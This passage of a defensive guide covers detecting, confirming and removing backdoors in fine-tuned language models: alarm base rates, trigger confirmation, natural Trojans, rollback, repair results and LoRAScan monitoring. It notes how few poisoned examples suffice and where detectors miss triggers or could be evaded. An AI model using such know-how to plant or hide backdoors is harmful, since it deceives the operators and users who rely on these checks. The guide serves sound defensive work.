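The publisher of the base model can also affect later updates by planting a dormant backdoor, like the one Gloaguen and colleagues built. A backdoor that first appears in version 6 may therefore come from someone who had full control of version 0's weights.

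## What to do after an alarm and after a clean result

A scan can raise an alarm on a model that has no backdoor, and it can miss a backdoor that is there. How much an alarm or a clean result should change a team's mind depends on the scan's error rates and on how common backdoors are.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose one update in 1,000 has a backdoor. Suppose also that a scan catches 87.8% of those, the rate for Microsoft's scanner on its 41 test models, and flags 1% of clean updates. Out of 100,000 updates, the scan would flag about 88 of the 100 with a backdoor and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Of these about 1,087 alarms, 8% would be real.

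Nobody has measured how often real updates contain backdoors, so the first number is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Updates with a backdoor | Real alarms, 1% false positive rate | Real alarms, 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

Even in the 8% case, a backdoor is about 80 times as likely after the alarm as it was before the scan. That justifies holding the release for a few days, but not accusing a data supplier. If a different scan with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a backdoor rises to 89%, provided the two scans' errors are independent. A second alarm from the same scan raises the chance much less.

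### Confirming an alarm

Suppose the organisation in the running example scans version 6 with Khilar's method, which returns the word "ledger". The team should keep version 5 in service while it investigates.

The team can start by adding "ledger" to prompts that the scan didn't use, because a scan picks candidates that stand out on its own prompts, and some will stand out by luck. The new prompts also have to give the payload a chance to appear. This payload appears only when a question contains a wrong suggestion, but the team doesn't know that yet, so it should mix several kinds of request and read the answers.

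A strong backdoor will be obvious. For a weak one, the team can count how often the bad behaviour appears with and without the candidate and run a standard test for the difference between two shares:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts, and p is the share in the combined groups. If the model misbehaves on 20 of 200 prompts with the candidate and 5 of 200 without it, z is about 3.1. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 500 tests. A team that tries ten candidates should require a larger gap, because each test adds another chance of a false positive.

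The team should run the same prompts on version 5 and try a few unrelated odd words on version 6. If version 5 reacts to "ledger" too, the sixth batch didn't cause the problem. If many odd words have the same effect, the candidate is probably a jailbreak.

In this case, "ledger" alone may do nothing because the full trigger is "Quartz ledger:". Searching the sixth batch for "ledger" would turn up the attacker's examples and settle the matter faster than more prompting.

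The last check is a control like the ones Petrowitsch and colleagues trained. The team fine-tunes version 5 again on the same 10,000 questions with the same settings, but replaces the suspicious answers with honest ones. If the team hasn't found the suspicious examples, it can have version 5 write all the answers. If the scan flags the control as strongly as it flagged version 6, the scan is probably reacting to the questions. If the trigger works on version 6 but not on the control, the answers in the batch taught the model to misbehave.

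The results can also point to a different culprit:

| What the team finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Version 6 misbehaves, version 5 doesn't, and the batch contains matching bad answers | A poisoned batch |
| Every version from 0 to 6 misbehaves | A backdoor or weakness in the base model |
| Version 6 misbehaves, and so does a copy of version 0 fine-tuned on trusted data | A dormant backdoor in the base model |
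| Version 6 misbehaves, but training version 5 on the same batch again doesn't reproduce it | Someone tampered with the training or the weights |
| No version misbehaves | A false alarm, a trigger the team has only partly recovered, or a backdoor that no longer works |

A confirmed trigger may not be malicious. Some developers plant a secret phrase as a fingerprint so that they can recognise copies of their model. Microsoft says its scanner may miss fingerprints, but another scan might find one, and the publisher of the base model could explain it.

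### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A model can also learn something like a backdoor by accident, which Reese and colleagues call a natural Trojan. In one of their examples, a model sorts aerial photographs by type of site. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the model may label a base with a soccer field as a school. An army that noticed this could build a soccer field to disguise its base.

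TrojAI's test teams suspected that such shortcuts cause false alarms. They looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misjudged, based on each team's best detector. Over twelve contest rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share per round ranged from 1% to 14%.

In one round, half of these models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 data sets. In some rounds, they tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models. The test teams didn't establish that the models contained shortcuts, or that the training settings caused the errors. But these similarities are a reason to doubt that two scanners' false alarms are independent, so the 89% above is probably too high.

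The test teams also checked whether accidental triggers work as well as planted ones. They took classifiers of traffic signs, some clean and some backdoored, and searched for small patches that made each one misread a sign. Small patches on the sign had high success rates only in the backdoored models, where the teams had often rediscovered the planted trigger. When the search started from a type of sign the attacker had targeted, 73% of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time had the same effect as the attacker's trigger.

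So in those classifiers, a trigger that works nearly every time was probably planted. This rule is less reliable for language models, because almost any random token could make one of Hughes and colleagues' models give the wrong safety label.

For language models, Reese and colleagues describe natural Trojans as biases or chance patterns in honest training data, but they tested only planted triggers. In one experiment, they compared a clean copy of Gemma-2 with two backdoored copies, one triggered by "thick" and the other by "seriously". Each word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. A team could make the same comparison between versions 5 and 6 for a candidate trigger. But the result comes from only five prompts per word and can't show whether attention separates planted triggers from accidental ones.

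In the running example, overly polite staff might create a shortcut by approving answers that agreed with customers who said they were teachers, even when those customers were wrong. The model could then learn to agree with anyone who claims to be a teacher. The fresh prompts, the control and the data search would all give the same results as for a planted backdoor, and only the origin of the examples would suggest an accident. The organisation shouldn't release the model in either case, but whether the shortcut was an accident matters when it decides what to do about the people who supplied the data.

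### Going back or repairing

Once the team has confirmed the backdoor, it can go back to version 5 or try to remove the backdoor from version 6. Going back is simpler if the team has kept its old versions and batches. It deletes the 100 examples and trains version 5 on the other 9,900. If it doesn't find the backdoor until version 12, it has to repeat seven fine-tunes and scan the results again.

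The cleaning doesn't have to be perfect. If the team finds 95 of the 100 examples, the remaining five are probably too few to plant the backdoor again, since Souly and colleagues' attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo needed at least 20. Before going back to an earlier version, the team should test the known trigger on version 5 and every version before it, in case the same supplier contributed to an earlier batch.

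Rolling back doesn't help if the backdoor was already in version 0, and it isn't possible if the team downloaded a finished model and has no earlier version. In either case, the team has to switch to another model or try to repair the one it has.

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 100% to 8% and accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.80, fidelity is 0.92 × 0.91, or about 0.84. For language models, a score on a general knowledge test replaces accuracy. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, deleting some of the weights scored 0.52. The best method reported for the same set, which corrects the model's activations as it runs, scored well above 0.9, but the triggers still worked 7% of the time.

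Results on language models are worse. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried seven repair methods on 75 backdoored adapters. Without repair, the payload appeared on 97% of triggered inputs. Further fine-tuning on clean data cut that to 9%, while the other six left it at 91% on average.

The 9% hides a serious side effect. One of the payloads was complying with harmful requests, and for this payload clean fine-tuning had the following results:

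| Base model | Complies with trigger, before → after | Complies without trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 86% → 10% | 25% → 8% |
| Llama-3 | 86% → 52% | 3% → 52% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 86% → 40% | 4% → 38% |
| Vicuna | 88% → 2% | 12% → 2% |
| Llama-2 | 87% → 41% | 3% → 38% |

In three of the five models, the trigger lost most of its effect because the model now complied with many harmful requests even without it. A team that tested only triggered prompts would have counted this as progress.

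Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they tried can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing is left. One reason is that most repairs rely on rules of thumb, which an attacker who knows them can often defeat. A team can also measure the attack success rate only for triggers it knows, and an attacker can plant several in one model, so a repair that disables "Quartz ledger:" may leave another one working. A repaired model is therefore a new version that needs its own scans, and a team with a clean earlier version should prefer to go back to it.

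### What to record after a clean scan

In the example with 100,000 updates, 98,913 pass the scan, and about 12 of those have a backdoor. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,100. If only 70% of backdoors are of a kind the scan can find, a clean result lowers the chance only to 1 in 2,600. If the team is mainly worried about a topic trigger, which the scan cannot detect, a clean result gives no reassurance.

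So a note that says "version 6: clean" is nearly useless a year later. The record should let someone else repeat the scan and work out what it could have found. With made-up results, the entry for version 6 might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Version 6 and its hash |
| Reference | Version 5 and its hash |
| Scan | Name, code version, settings and random seeds |
| Threshold | 4.2, the highest score among 60 clean fine-tunes |
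| Detection of withheld phrase triggers | 9 of 10 |
| Detection of withheld topic triggers | 0 of 10 |
| False alarms on new clean models | 1 of 40 |
| Result | Highest score 3.9, with the ten best candidates attached |

Error rates should appear as counts, because "90%" could mean nine models out of ten or 900 out of 1,000. The score should appear alongside the verdict. If a version passes with a score of 3.9 against a threshold of 4.2, the team may still want to read the candidates because the score was so close. If the team later lowers the threshold, it can also use the old scores to see which earlier versions would fail, without scanning them again.

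Microsoft argues that a repeatable and auditable approach can reduce the risk, even though no complex system can eliminate it. Reese and colleagues recommend that a red team assigned to attack the system, or a certification body, test models before they go into critical systems. Either would need records like this one to check the model team's work.

### Scanning old versions again

Most of the language-model scans described so far date from 2026, and better ones will probably follow. When a better scan comes out, the team should run it on the archived versions of the model as well as the current version.

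If a backdoor was introduced in version 6, it is likely to be strongest there, since later clean training tends to weaken it. A new scan might find it in version 6 but miss it in version 12, where an attacker could still be using it. Scanning old versions also helps show when the backdoor was introduced. If version 5 passes and version 6 fails, the team knows which batch of data to search, which supplier to ask about and which months of customer conversations to review.

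If version 12 fails and version 0 passes, the team can find the first bad version in at most four scans by scanning the middle version and halving the range each time. But if a scan misses the backdoor even once, the search will identify the wrong version. With only thirteen versions, it is safer to scan them all and accept a few more false alarms.

### Checking the data

Scanning the model is only one of several defences against backdoors. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. Reese and colleagues recommend sourcing data carefully, checking where a model came from, and filtering and monitoring once the model is in use.

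Data checks can catch a poisoned example whatever its trigger is. Reading random examples is inefficient, as the first section showed. Instead, the team can run version 5 on all 10,000 questions and read only the examples where its answer disagrees with the approved one.

Suppose version 5 is right 88% of the time, as Khilar's models were, and gives honest answers to all the attacker's questions. Its answers would differ from about 1,190 of the legitimate answers and all 100 poisoned ones. Poisoned examples would make up 8% of these mismatches, compared with 1% of the whole batch. A reviewer who read 100 random examples from the whole batch would have a 37% chance of seeing no poison, compared with about 0.03% if the 100 came from the mismatches.

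This is an untested illustration. It works best for questions with one right answer. A model that already tends to agree with users would miss many of the poisoned examples, and an attacker could choose a payload that looks like a matter of taste.

The team should also store the supplier, date and last editor of every example. Then, if it finds the 100 examples and they all came from one contractor, it can pull everything else that contractor supplied. None of this helps against a dormant backdoor in the base model or someone who edits the weights, so the team still needs the model scans.

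### Watching live prompts

A scan has to guess or reconstruct the trigger. Monitoring live prompts avoids this because an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. LoRAScan, which Obidov and colleagues published in August 2026, does this monitoring for models that run with an adapter from an untrusted source. It leaves the adapter unchanged and rejects prompts that seem to contain a trigger.

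At each place where an adapter is attached to the model, the first of its two thin matrices compresses the activations into a few numbers per token, and LoRAScan measures how large those numbers are. For a prompt x at place m, let M be the largest value over all the tokens and ā the average. The spike score is

s(x) = M log(1 + M / ā)

It is high when one or a few tokens produce a much stronger reaction than the rest. If ā is 1, a prompt with a peak of 3 scores 4.2, and one with a peak of 6 scores 11.7.

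Before deployment, the tester runs 40 ordinary prompts and keeps the 5% of places where the score varies least, because a spike is easiest to see there. LoRAScan then converts each new prompt's scores at these places to standard scores, averages them, and rejects the prompt if the average is far above its usual range. This method rejected 98% of triggered prompts, compared with 81% when it used all the places and 55% when it used a random 5%.

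Obidov and colleagues tested the 75 adapters on five model families, with five kinds of attack and three payloads. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and let through 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. It took 12 seconds to set up and about 0.03 seconds per prompt.

Letting through 96.59% of legitimate requests means rejecting about 341 in every 10,000. If one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about 0.3% of the rejections would be correct. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would have rejected about one clean prompt in 1,000, roughly a thirtieth of the actual rate. A customer-service team might prefer to log the rejected prompts, or send them to version 5, and investigate only when the same odd phrase keeps appearing.

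The tests used words and phrases as triggers. A topic or a writing style is spread over the whole prompt, so it may not produce a sharp spike, and LoRAScan could miss it, as scans that look for fixed strings do. Obidov and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to the method, though they mention that an attacker could train an adapter to smooth out its spikes. The attacker in the running example couldn't do that by supplying data, but LoRAScan would work in that example only if the organisation trained its updates as adapters and kept them separate from the base model.

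Linear probes can also detect triggered prompts, and in TrojAI's experiments on language models they often worked best in the early to middle layers. Training a probe requires triggered examples, and after a confirmed alarm the team has 100 from the sixth batch. The team could train a probe on version 6 and run it over the stored conversations from the months when the backdoored model was in service, to look for people who used the trigger or a variation on it.
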